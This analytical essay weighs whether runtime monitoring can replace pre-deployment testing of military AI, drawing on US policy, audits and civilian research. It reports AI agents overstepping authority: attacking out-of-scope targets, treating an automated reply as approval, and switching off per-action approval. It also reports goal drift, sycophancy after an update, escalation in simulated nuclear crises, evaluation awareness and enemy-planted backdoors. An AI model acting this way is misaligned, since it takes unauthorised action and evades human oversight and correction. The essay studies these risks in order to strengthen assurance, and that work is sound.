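# Runtime monitoring as a substitute for pre-deployment assurance of military AI dispositions

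## What operational testing covers and what monitoring is asked to add

Runtime monitoring of a military AI system means collecting and judging evidence about the system's behaviour while it is in use. Operational testing, the older safeguard, takes place before fielding. Real users try the system in realistic conditions, and a test organisation judges whether it works for its mission. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots and AI agents, are harder to test this way because vendors replace them every few months and because a model may behave differently in a trial than in the field. These problems have led to interest in whether monitoring could make up for what trials miss, or even take their place. Most of the public evidence comes from the United States, and much of that comes from civilian uses of AI.

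In a hypothetical case, a headquarters staff receives a planning assistant that runs on a commercial language model. It reads logistics databases, drafts movement plans and prepares transport requests. Its orders require a named officer to approve each request before it goes out. In a two-week trial, planners give it 200 tasks. Its plans are accurate, it saves the staff time, and every request waits for approval, so it passes. Five months later, after the vendor has updated the model, the assistant is deep in a long session on a fuel shortage while the approving officer is asleep. Its plan is good, but it files the transport request under another officer's standing authority without anyone's approval.

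The US military is working on tools of this sort. In January, the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, issued an AI strategy that includes a project called Agent Network. The project is for AI agents that support decisions "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it.

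The assistant may have been able to misuse the other officer's authority from its first day, but the trial did not establish whether it was inclined to. That inclination is a disposition, which is what a model tends to do across situations rather than what it is able to do. AI researchers also call it a propensity. A commander who relies on the assistant wants assurance, meaning evidence and argument that justify relying on a system for a stated use. The trial provided a good deal of assurance about the quality of the plans, but less about dispositions than 200 clean tasks might suggest. If the assistant oversteps once in every 1,000 tasks, the chance of seeing no overstep in 200 tasks is 0.999 to the power of 200, or about 82 per cent. At 50 tasks a day in service, the same rate produces an overstep about every 20 days. This calculation assumes that the rate is the same in the test as in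 the field and that the update did not change it, so the trial may be even weaker evidence than the 82 per cent figure implies.

A commander could use monitoring to complement the trial or to replace it. As a complement, monitoring checks whether the trial's findings still hold, and if it misses a failure, other safeguards may catch it. If monitoring replaces the trial, the staff starts using the assistant with little evidence about its dispositions and relies on noticing trouble in time. The case for fielding the assistant then depends on the monitor's detection rate (the share of real failures that it flags), its false-alarm rate (the share of harmless events that it flags) and its detection delay (the time from the start of a failure until someone who can act learns of it). Even a monitor that does well on all three measures catches its first failure only after that failure has begun in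 live operations.

### The manual for testing AI

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets out the US rules for operational testing of AI systems. It took effect on 9 December 2024 with the approval of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office (DOT&E) oversees operational tests of the armed services' major systems.

Testers judge a system on its operational effectiveness, suitability, survivability and, where it applies, lethality. For the AI model inside the system, they use measures such as accuracy (the percentage of its predictions that are correct), precision (the share of the cases it labelled positive that really were positive) and recall (the share of positive cases it found). A monitor's detection rate is also recall, but measured on the system's misbehaviour instead of its task. Some of the evidence must come from an independent test dataset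 that developers never see, that shares no items with the training data, and that includes inputs unlike those in training.

Testers also have to assess the system together with its users. They measure how often the system does its assigned tasks correctly, how often it performs unintended tasks, how fast it responds and how much work it can handle. They judge whether users can predict and interpret its actions, including when it leaves its expected performance envelope, and can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour.

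The manual comes closest to measuring disposition with its count of unintended tasks and its requirement to characterise "emergent behavior", meaning unexpected patterns that arise from interactions inside a complex system. If the planning assistant had filed an unapproved request during the trial, a tester following the manual would have recorded it. Test plans must also allow for conditions that push a system outside its expected parameters. These could include a fuel shortage and a sleeping officer, but the manual's examples are data poisoning (corrupting the data that a model learns from) and hallucination (invented or unfaithful output). No procedure covers evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. Testers could examine dispositions under these headings, but they are not required to.

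Several duties continue after a system is fielded. Every test strategy must include a system monitoring plan to identify changes in design or environment that may call for more testing. Programme managers must set criteria that trigger new tests and performance reports once the system is in service. Test organisations must enable "timely detection of data drift", which occurs when live inputs come to differ from the data the developer used to train and test the model. They must also support monitoring of the fielded system through means such as automated alert or disengage functions, and through the ability to return to an earlier version or a safer mode when performance becomes a problem.

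Monitoring here complements testing, and the monitoring plan is largely a way to identify when the system needs retesting. The manual sets no minimum detection rate, no limit on false alarms, and no figure for "timely". Drift detection would probably not have helped with the planning assistant, since logistics traffic during a fuel shortage may be statistically similar to traffic in any other week. Reverting to the earlier version would help if the staff connected the overstep with the update and the earlier version did not have the same tendency.

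The manual does not cover the planning assistant. Its applicability clause excludes reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code, including language models) and "other advanced types of AI", and says the manual will be updated when test procedures for them mature. The manual focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, as a target classifier does. A programme that contains a language model presumably still falls under the department's general instruction on operational testing, DoD Instruction 5000.98, but its testers have no AI-specific procedures to follow.

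The promised update does not seem to have arrived. The Department of War's *DoW Manuals & Publications*, which has entries as recent as 10 July 2026, still dates the manual to December 2024 and lists no changes to it. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* lists no later change to Instruction 5000.98. It does list a February 2025 guidebook on developmental testing of AI systems, the engineering tests that precede operational ones. A newer instruction does require monitoring, but of programmers' tools. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that, since 8 September 2026, approved AI coding services must let designated authorities audit and monitor their use.

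### A smaller test office

DOT&E issued the manual, so writing the missing procedures is presumably its job too, but it has far fewer people than when it wrote the first set. In May 2025 the Secretary of Defense, Pete Hegseth, ordered the office to drop functions that no statute requires and to cut its civilian staff. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, reviewed the results in *Weapon Systems Testing*, published on 30 June 2026.

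GAO counted 30 authorised civilian posts in the office in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026. The Office of Senator Warren (2026), citing GAO's review, and Military Times both put the number before the cut at 126, but GAO's breakdown by work area adds up to only 89 for May 2025. The breakdown has no row under the name of the directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies, which the reorganisation abolished, and this may explain part of the difference. The office lost 76 per cent of its posts if it started with 126, or 66 per cent if it started with 89. In January 2026, after the partial recovery, it had between 36 and 51 per cent of its original posts.

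The list of programmes that DOT&E oversees fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, after four years between 237 and 266. The staff cuts do not account for all of the drop. Military Times, citing the review, reports that some programmes left the list because they had finished testing, and others because the services had cancelled or merged them or DOT&E judged oversight no longer necessary. The effect of the cuts on the remaining programmes is clearer. Action officers, who assess individual programmes, told GAO that they now had more programmes, or programmes outside their expertise, and that this raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented shortfalls. GAO reported no confirmed case of this. A work stoppage on a support contract also disrupted the office's access to test data for about two months.

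These findings concern weapons testing in general, but it is fairly safe to infer that they apply to AI. One of the abolished directorates handled emerging technologies. Also, as of February 2026, the office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 active programmes on the "middle tier" acquisition pathway, which lets the services field new capabilities faster by skipping some of the usual steps. Software that changes quickly is a natural candidate for such pathways.

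If monitoring took over some of the work of pre-deployment testing, the department would need people to do it, and it has few. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (14 October 2026) reports that the department had 378 AI use cases as of February. Those the auditors examined included agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out multi-step tasks with some independence. According to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), the division that oversees responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts, and 29 of the 64 efforts in its implementation plan remained incomplete in April.

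The auditors also surveyed ten officials, each involved in building an AI weapon or tool. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that three of them did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, although departmental guidance from 2021 encourages it. The sample is small, some of the projects were at an early stage, and the officials' uncertainty does not mean that no monitoring will happen. Still, an official who planned to rely on monitoring to justify fielding a system would need to know whether it would take place.

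### New models within 30 days

In its January strategy, the Department of War directs its Chief Digital and AI Office to establish a delivery cadence with vendors that "enables the latest models to be deployed within 30 days of public release", and makes this a primary criterion for buying models. The office must make deployment at that speed possible, but the strategy sets no deadline for a given headquarters to switch models. Hegseth does write in the same passage that the department cannot work with models that are "months or years old".

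Past practice was far slower. According to Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026), Microsoft took 18 months to make OpenAI's GPT-4 available in its cloud for top-secret government work. Current practice may also fall short of the 30-day aim. In January, Annett and Giordano (2026) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* that the department already planned to integrate Grok, the model from Elon Musk's xAI, into its networks. Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* that Grok and ChatGPT joined the department's AI portal, GenAI.mil, only on 31 August. Connecting a new vendor is harder than updating a model from one already on the portal, so these seven months don't measure the update cycle, but they do suggest that the 30 days should be read as a target.

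Even at half that speed, testing would have trouble keeping up. The manual requires operational testing to match the development cadence of the AI model but gives no procedure for doing so within weeks. If the vendor of the planning assistant releases one successor in spring and another in summer, and the staff adopts both, then by autumn the trial report describes a model two generations old. Its findings about dispositions apply to the successors only if they share those dispositions, which nobody has checked.

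Hegseth writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how closely a model's behavior matches what the people responsible for it intend. He lists test and evaluation among the areas in which the department must eliminate "blockers", and sets up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive non-statutory requirements. Much of the manual is departmental policy, so the board could presumably waive it. He orders the department to measure success by speed of deployment, cycle time, usage and impact on the mission. One further measure concerns disposition, a set of benchmarks for "model objectivity", by which he means truthful answers free of ideological tuning, but no measure covers whether a model stays within its orders.

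The strategy calls for continuous field experimentation, with feedback from operators within days. It does not propose replacing testing with monitoring, but that could happen without anyone deciding on it. If models arrive faster than they can be tested, most of the evidence a commander has will come from use.

### The state of monitoring practice

A civilian review by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency, examined how ready monitoring is for such a role. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), issued in March as NIST AI 800-4, defines monitoring broadly, as any type of measurement of a system once it is in at least partial working operation. The review drew on 87 papers and on three workshops held in April and May 2025 with about 200 outside experts and specialists from more than ten federal agencies.

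They sort what people monitor into six categories:

- functionality: whether the system continues to work as intended
- operations: whether its infrastructure gives consistent service
- human factors: whether it is transparent to people and its outputs are of high quality
- security: where it is open to attack and misuse
- compliance: whether it adheres to laws, rules and directives
- large-scale impacts: whether its wider effects are good for people

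Disposition has no category of its own. The planning assistant's overstep would be a functionality failure and a compliance breach, and perhaps a security incident, since it involved someone else's authority. If an organisation gave each category to a different team, it could easily happen that no team considered the overstep its responsibility.

Rao and colleagues found no agreement on monitoring methods, and they describe best practices, validated methods and even common terminology as nascent. Workshop participants complained that they had no standards to monitor against, that it was often unclear what to measure and how, and that nobody had settled what to do once a monitor found an anomaly. One said that recording uncertainty in monitoring results was important and "in fact, ignored". Another asked how to monitor at all on an air-gapped network. Much military work is normally done on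 such networks, which have no connection to outside networks and let data out and updates in only by controlled transfer.

Testers also have difficulty getting access to the inside of the model. Rao and colleagues cite an exercise in which several teams tried to detect a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the team without it failed. The manual requires programme managers to secure training data for testers, but it excludes generative AI, so a staff that buys a commercial language model cannot rely on that requirement.

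Rao and colleagues present monitoring as a necessary complement to pre-release evaluation. They point out that evaluations are mostly done in controlled settings, that a model can respond differently to the same input on different occasions, and that some models have detected that they were being evaluated. These points support monitoring a model after testing it but don't justify skipping the test, especially since monitoring methods are immature. The evidence comes mainly from commercial and civil-government use. Military conditions seem more likely to make monitoring harder than easier, though the workshops did not measure this.

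There are four main candidates for monitoring a system like the planning assistant. In shadow deployment, the staff runs the model on live inputs, but its outputs have no effect on operations. The updated assistant could draft the fuel plan but not file anything. A canary task is a task with a known correct response, planted in the live workload to see what the model does. It could be a made-up shortage with an unapproved shortcut available. A behavioural monitor is software or a person that scores the model's outputs, actions, written reasoning or internal activity for signs of misbehaviour. A tripwire is a condition set in advance that, when met, automatically stops or restricts the model or hands its work over. For the assistant, that condition might be any request under the authority of an officer who is not logged in.

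## The failures that monitoring would have to detect

Most faults that a monitor finds in a fielded language model will be ordinary errors, in which the model attempts the right task and gets it wrong. For example, it may misread a grid reference or hallucinate a fuel stock. In a dispositional failure, the model could have followed its orders but did something else. The planning assistant had waited for approval 200 times in its trial, so it was able to wait when it overstepped during the fuel shortage.

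A monitor needs different information to catch each failure. It can catch an invented fuel stock by checking the database. The assistant's unapproved request, however, was accurate and properly formatted, so a monitor that checked only facts and formats would have passed it. To catch that request, a monitor has to compare what the assistant did with what its orders allowed.

Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, make a similar distinction for military AI. Their proposed five-criterion readiness framework treats alignment separately from "justified confidence", which covers accuracy and error rates. In one of their examples, a loitering munition, which circles an area before it strikes, might recognise targets perfectly and still fail on alignment because it looked for them outside its authorised area. They blur the distinction somewhat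 by also expecting alignment checks to reduce hallucination, and some real cases are hard to classify. A model that gives a wrong fuel figure has made an error. If it also claims to have checked the figure, but its log shows no check, the false claim looks more like a disposition.

Browne and Bailey concede that alignment testing may miss failures, particularly in situations without precedent. Four conditions are especially hard to reproduce in a two-week trial: real stakes, long use, a future version of the model, and an enemy who has prepared a trigger. For failures under each condition, a commander would want to know whether they leave a trace the monitor can detect, how often they occur, how quickly they cause harm, and whether the harm can be undone. Staff must watch longer to see a rare failure, and they must detect a fast-acting one sooner for the alarm to be useful. A late alarm helps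 little if nobody can undo the harm.

### Real stakes

Suppose a headquarters uses a language model to draft and rank courses of action. In exercises, it usually ranks restrained options near the top. In a real confrontation, with a deadline twelve hours away and the position worsening, it ranks an early strike first and no longer lists pulling back as an option. The staff can see the ranking, which looks defensible, but they are less likely to notice that pulling back is missing from it.

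Kenneth Payne of King's College London has measured this kind of change in simulated nuclear crises. For *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne had three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at once, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models saw only verbal descriptions of the options, but Payne scored each option on a scale where 450 meant the use of tactical nuclear weapons, 850 a threat of strategic nuclear strikes and 1,000 all-out nuclear war.

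Nine games were open-ended and twelve had a deadline, and GPT-5.2 escalated much further in those with a deadline. Its median peak of escalation rose from 175 without a deadline to 900 with one, and its use of tactical nuclear weapons rose from 17 per cent of games to all of them. Against the other two models, it lost all four of its open-ended games and won six of eight with a deadline. A tester who had run only open-ended scenarios would have concluded that GPT-5.2 was the restrained model. None of the three models ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases a rule that simulates accidents had replaced GPT-5.2's move with a more violent one.

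Payne ran only a small number of games, and he acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of a deadline from the rest of the scenario that contained it. He also cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues, who compared language models with national security experts in a US–China crisis scenario and found the models significantly more aggressive. That study was also a simulation. Payne calls his own scenarios deliberately artificial, and his models played national leaders, whereas a headquarters would use a model as an adviser.

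More games would not solve the main problem, which is that a model may behave differently in a simulation than in a real crisis. Nothing happens to anyone when a simulated deadline expires. A model that recognises that the scenario is fictional might escalate more freely, or it might hold back because it treats the exercise as a test. Researchers can't tell which without a real crisis for comparison, and nobody will create one for research.

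Live incidents are of limited help in judging how common a failure is. In a civilian cyber test that turned out to have real consequences, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found that agents had acted without authority against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. To learn how common the behaviour was more generally, AISI went back to simulation and built 100 scenarios, which it describes in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026).

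It is therefore unknown how often a military model would fail in this way, and measuring the rate through monitoring will be slow because real crises are rare. The harm occurs when an officer acts on the advice, which could be days later or, near a deadline, minutes later. The staff can discard a bad ranking until it leads to a strike, which is irreversible.

### Long use

An agent schedules maintenance for a squadron of transport aircraft. Its orders are first to keep every aircraft within inspection limits, and then to make as many available as it can. By the second week it is treating availability as the goal. It defers inspections by a day or two at a time, using a waiver meant for emergencies. Every deferral is in the log, and each looks minor.

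Researchers call this goal drift. Arike and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, define it as an agent's tendency to deviate from a neutral baseline when its environment contains competing goals, or after it has pursued another goal as a means to its own. The maintenance agent has competing goals because every inspection takes an aircraft out of service. Arike and colleagues measured drift over more than 100,000 tokens (word fragments), or very roughly 75,000 English words. All the agents they evaluated tended to drift more when the task required them to adapt over a long period and when they were under adversarial pressure. This seems partly due to agents becoming more inclined to continue existing patterns as a session gets longer.

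Newer agents drift less on their own, but they can inherit drift from weaker agents. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) describes a stock-trading simulation in which agents had to maximise a fictional hedge fund's profits. Recent models held strongly to that goal, even under pressure to abandon it. But when the researchers gave them the record of a session in which a weaker agent had already drifted, they often adopted the drift and failed to correct it. This is a risk for a department that wants new models within 30 days of release, because a new model may take over the old one's unfinished work along with its log. If a squadron replaced its maintenance agent in the third week, the replacement might also defer inspections.

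These are civilian results from artificial tasks, and the sessions may be short by current standards. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra's median run in a recent cyber test lasted 15.4 hours and used 73.1 million tokens. Such runs aren't strictly comparable to the sessions in which drift was measured, since a long run may consist of many shorter stretches, but military agents could easily work for far longer than those sessions. No rate of drift from field use is available.

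Drift at least leaves a trace. A monitor would probably catch the maintenance agent if it counted waivers per week, but would probably miss it if it judged each deferral separately. The harm usually builds over days or weeks, and the squadron can catch up on inspections if someone notices before an aircraft fails. Sahoo (2026) warns in *The Controllability Trap* that minor actions, each of them authorised, can add up to something irreversible. The paper proposes a governance framework that would give each military agent a budget for such actions and make it pause for a human when it had spent the budget.

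### A model update after the test

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT, and the model became sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which OpenAI published the following month, attributed the change to several training adjustments that had each looked beneficial but together weakened the reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. One of the adjustments was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

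OpenAI's pre-release evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no pre-launch evaluation for sycophancy, and it released the update. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had made the sycophancy clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

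Watching the model in use revealed within about two days what the tests had missed, which is the best argument for monitoring in this section. A military staff would have trouble repeating this, because ChatGPT had an enormous public to notice the change and an intelligence cell might have forty analysts. Suppose the cell uses an assistant to challenge its draft assessments, and after an update the assistant stops pointing out reports that contradict a draft and instead supports whatever the analyst already believes. The analysts may well rate the new version higher, as OpenAI's trial users did. No single answer looks wrong, and the fault shows up only if someone gives both versions the same drafts. Meanwhile, the bad assessments could reach a commander's briefing on the first day. Going back to the earlier version, if the cell still has a copy, would not undo decisions already carried out.

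An update can also make a model more likely to exceed its authority. In September 2026 AISI published *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether three OpenAI models would attack outside software that nobody had asked them to touch. The researchers gave each model difficult cybersecurity challenges with a list of permitted targets. The scenarios described a series of failed attempts and included what looked like an accidental internet connection. Other language models simulated all network responses, so the tested models could not reach any real system. The team wrote 100 scenarios and ran each five times, with OpenAI's safeguards against cyberattacks switched off.

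In AISI's tests, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra carried out a complete, unrequested attack on an out-of-scope target in 29.2 per cent of runs, and its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The older GPT-5.5 never did, though AISI tested it on fewer scenarios. Some runs ended before the model could finish, so the true rates in these scenarios may be higher.

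Clearer orders made a large difference. AISI took the ten scenarios in which Astra had misbehaved most and added the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope." Complete attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. Much of the behaviour therefore seems to depend on how the model interprets limits that its orders don't fully state, but unclear orders cannot explain the remaining four attacks. In the same ten scenarios without the added sentence, Astra asked for permission at least once in 82 per cent of runs. It received only an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and in 44 per cent of runs it treated this as approval. The planning assistant could face much the same conditions if the approving officer were asleep with an automatic reply switched on.

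Souly and colleagues do not attribute the whole increase to a change in disposition. Astra mentioned signs of simulation more often than the older models did, and sometimes gave them as its reason for attacking. But it also frequently attacked when it was unsure whether its targets were real, and in some runs it attacked a target it had earlier described as probably real, so the simulation does not fully excuse the attacks.

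OpenAI, however, describes Astra in its safety overview as better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope, based partly on its own simulation with more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its coding agent. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a post by the software-security company Socket, reports 34 serious flags for Astra in 54,218 tasks, against 73 for Sol. In one of the flagged Astra cases, which resembles the planning assistant's overstep, the model switched off the requirement for someone to approve each action and then scheduled an automated job.

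The two results are compatible. OpenAI used tasks from inside the company, while AISI wrote scenarios to draw out one behaviour in a model that had run out of legitimate options. An update could easily reduce oversteps in routine work and increase them under pressure, so a single failure rate is almost meaningless for monitoring. At OpenAI's rate of about one serious flag in 1,600 tasks, a staff that gives its assistant 50 tasks a day would see one a month on average. Under AISI's conditions, it might see several in a day. Neither rate comes from military use or necessarily applies to the next version. By December, Help Net Security was reporting AISI's results for GPT-6.2 Astra, but these concerned the model's ability to break into a hardened network when told to, rather than its tendency to overstep.

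### A trigger supplied by an enemy

An enemy has two main ways to plant a trigger. It can create a backdoor by poisoning the training data, so that the model behaves normally until a particular phrase or image appears in its input. It can also place false information or hidden instructions in material that the model reads while in use. AISI published research with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute in October 2025 which suggested that data poisoning may be easier than researchers had believed.

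An assistant that summarises intercepted radio traffic could have a backdoor that makes it omit one armoured brigade whenever the traffic contains a certain harmless-looking string. If the enemy first sends the string after eight months, the summaries until then will be complete and a monitor will have had nothing to detect. Those eight months are therefore no evidence that the backdoor is absent. Once the string appears, the summaries still read well, so someone would have to compare them with the original intercepts to notice the omission.

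Failures that follow from false information in the material a model works from are harder to classify. In a hypothetical scenario from Sahoo, eight surveillance drones watch a river crossing, and an enemy feeds them false sensor data about a valuable target. Three of them treat it as real. This is an ordinary error, since the drones are doing their job with bad data. Five minutes later, the commander orders them to disregard the target. One drone acknowledges the order but moves only 40 per cent of its sensor time away from the area. That is a dispositional failure, brought out by the false data. Sahoo invented the numbers to illustrate the framework, and the scenario is not evidence of how often real drones would do this.

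An average frequency means little here, because the failure does not occur until the enemy wants it to, and then it may occur every time. The enemy will choose a moment when the harm comes quickly and is hard to reverse, such as the night before an attack, and may also interfere with the monitor. The enemy may not need a backdoor. If a deadline makes a model more aggressive, as it did in Payne's games, an enemy that can impose a deadline can bring out the same behaviour.

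### The four compared

The answers in this table are judgements based on the examples and the evidence above, and only a few of them rest on measurements.

| What brings the failure out | Military example | Does it leave a visible trace? | How often does it occur? | How fast does harm follow? | Can the harm be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real stakes | A planning tool favours an early strike in a real crisis | Partly: the ranking is on record, but the missing option is easy to overlook | Unknown, and real crises are rare | Minutes to days, once an officer acts on the advice | Bad advice can be discarded, but a strike is final |
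| Long use | A maintenance agent starts to defer inspections | Yes, as a trend in the log; hardly at all in a single entry | No field rate; more likely in long tasks that require adaptation | Days to weeks | Usually, if someone notices before an accident |
| Model update | An intelligence assistant starts to agree with its users | Hardly at all in one answer; yes when someone compares versions | Possibly in every session from the day of the update; the rate varies greatly with conditions | Hours to days | The old version can return quickly, but some decisions will stand |
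| Enemy trigger | A summarising assistant omits one enemy brigade | None before the trigger; afterwards only if someone checks the original material | Never until the enemy chooses, then possibly every time | Minutes to hours, at a time the enemy picks | Rarely |

Some failures will fit more than one row. The planning assistant overstepped after an update, late in a long session and during a real shortage, and an investigator might never establish which of these mattered most.

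The answers on how often these failures happen are the weakest, because there appears to be no public count of them in military use. A US Senate bill could help. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, reports that it would apply to companies with defence AI deals worth $100 million or more. They would have to tell the Pentagon when their models had evaded safeguards or acted autonomously without a prompt, and to report worrying behaviour within seven days of finding it material. But the reports would come from the companies, which may see little of what their models do on classified networks.

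## Shadow deployment: running the model on live inputs without authority

Shadow deployment lets a staff collect its own data on how a model behaves before the model has any authority. Nobody acts on the outputs, so the model does no harm if it oversteps. The method is therefore more like a long, realistic test than a safeguard on a working system. Of the four methods, it is the most natural candidate to replace part of the two-week trial.

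Suppose the headquarters wants to try the updated planning assistant before it replaces the current version. It would go through five steps:

1. Copy the inputs. Every supply report and tasking that reaches the planners also goes to the updated assistant, at the same time and in the same form.
2. Run the candidate. The staff freezes the model for the whole period and gives it the instructions it would have in service.
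3. Withhold the outputs. The planners don't see its plans, and the software records each transport request instead of sending it.
4. Compare. A reviewer, or another model acting as a grader, sets each output beside what the planners or the current assistant did.
5. Investigate the differences. Someone finds out whether the updated assistant was wrong, the planners were wrong, or both answers were acceptable.

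Reviewers can learn about the model's dispositions from a shadow run only if the software records attempted actions as well as finished plans, and if the reviewers check those actions against the orders. An attempt to file a request under another officer's authority would then appear in the log, even if the model's plan matched the human planners' plan.

### Silent trials in medicine

The best evidence on what the method catches comes from hospitals. *Artificial intelligence in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) lists several names for it, including "silent trial" and "shadow evaluation". *STEP* (2026), a paper on using AI to examine tissue samples, cites a review that identified 75 silent evaluations in 16 countries.

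*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman et al., 2022) describes a shadow deployment that successfully exposed a failure earlier testing had missed. The model used ultrasound images to predict whether an infant's swollen kidney would need surgery. On images held back from the original dataset, it scored 0.90 on a scale where 1 means perfect separation of the two groups and 0.5 is no better than chance. From August to December 2020, clinicians treated patients as usual while a separate team recorded the model's predictions for 523 kidneys. The score fell to 0.50, and at the chosen threshold the model flagged every kidney as obstructed.

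The researchers first suspected that the new patients were younger and had a different balance of left and right kidneys, but adjusting for age and side barely helped. Most of the problem came from the file format, since the original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. When the team saved the new images as JPEGs, the score rose to about 0.85. A retrained version scored about 0.91 in a second silent trial with 711 kidneys.

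The model had passed its test on held-out data, and the silent trial exposed a complete failure before it affected any patient. A silent trial could help a military staff in the same way if, say, a logistics feed changed its date format. But the medical literature is mostly about ordinary errors like this one. *DEPLOYR* (2023), which describes software for running models inside medical records, mentions data feeds that were connected wrongly and training cases that developers had selected using information available only later. An image classifier has no orders to exceed, so its silent trial is little evidence of how well the method would catch a language model exceeding its orders.

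Medicine also treats the silent trial as one stage among several. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* places it before live use and requires safety tests with adversarial inputs before the next stage. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, an NHS study, included the results of a shadow run in a formal safety case. A military programme might set out its assurance in the same kind of document. Practice still varies widely, and *Clinical AI Beyond Development* cites a 2026 review which noted that silent evaluation in healthcare had no formal guidance.

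Tesla tests new driving software in what it calls "shadow mode." According to DefenseScoop, the software runs in the background without controlling the car, and the data show how it would have performed. DefenseScoop's account gives no evidence of the faults this method has caught, so the medical trials remain the better guide.

### Replaying stored traffic

A live shadow run produces evidence only as fast as work comes in. With replay, the staff instead feeds the new model stored inputs. These are weeks or months old, but the model can process five months of them as fast as computing power allows.

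OpenAI has tested replay on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four versions of GPT-5, from August 2025 to March 2026. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) reports the results, expanding on a first post from December 2025. The researchers cut each conversation off after a user's message and had a newer model write the next reply. An automated audit searched the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and a grading model counted 20 known kinds. After the newer model's release, the same grading model counted misbehaviour in real traffic, so the researchers could check their forecasts.

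OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) compared replay with a set of prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. For kinds of banned content whose real rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between versions, replay predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases. The difficult prompts did so in 7 of 13, which is about as good as guessing. The median forecast of a rate was off by a factor of 1.5.

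One result bears directly on dispositions. The graders counted how often a model misstated what a tool had returned or invented a result. The actual rate rose from 65 per 100,000 replies with GPT-5.2 to 207 with GPT-5.4, and replay had forecast 198. An intelligence cell with a similar forecast would know before switching models that the new one was about three times as likely to report a database check it had not made.

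Replay also badly misjudged the rate of "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. The forecast was a fall from 11 to 1.7 per 100,000, but the real rate roughly tripled to 35. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay software and the live service, and say they have since addressed those differences. But a military staff would have to build its own replay software and could make similar mistakes.

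Replay was also no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same. Many rates hardly changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and for those, assuming no change was usually more accurate. Where a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay was closer in 8 of 11 cases. That is still a good reason to use replay, since a staff can't know in advance which rates will change. The team revised its GPT-5.4 predictions after the model was released, though before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes, so the test was not quite a pre-release forecast.

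Real inputs also make it harder for a model to tell that it is being tested. When the researchers had GPT-5.2 judge whether conversations came from real use or a test, it labelled as tests 5.4 per cent of real conversations, 5.1 per cent of replayed ones and at least 98.9 per cent of conventional evaluations. This is a large advantage over the two-week trial, but it may not hold for newer models. Transformer, an online publication about AI, reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra mentioned being evaluated much more often than its predecessor did. The graders that look for deception also depend on a model's written reasoning, and OpenAI acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol.

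Agents are harder to replay than chatbots because the databases and files they act on may have changed since the original session. Letting an untested model act on the live versions would give it the authority that shadow deployment is meant to withhold. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second model imitate the tools' responses in about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. The imitator could consult the original session, a copy of the code as it then stood, past tool responses and read-only network services. A judge model then tried to pick the real session from a pair. It chose the simulated one 11.6 per cent of the time when the imitator had none of these aids and 49.5 per cent when it had them all, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The judge and the imitator were both based on GPT-5.4, so the judge may have overlooked flaws that a person would notice. Simulating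 a headquarters would also require reconstructing more than a code repository, including how other units would have answered the assistant's messages.

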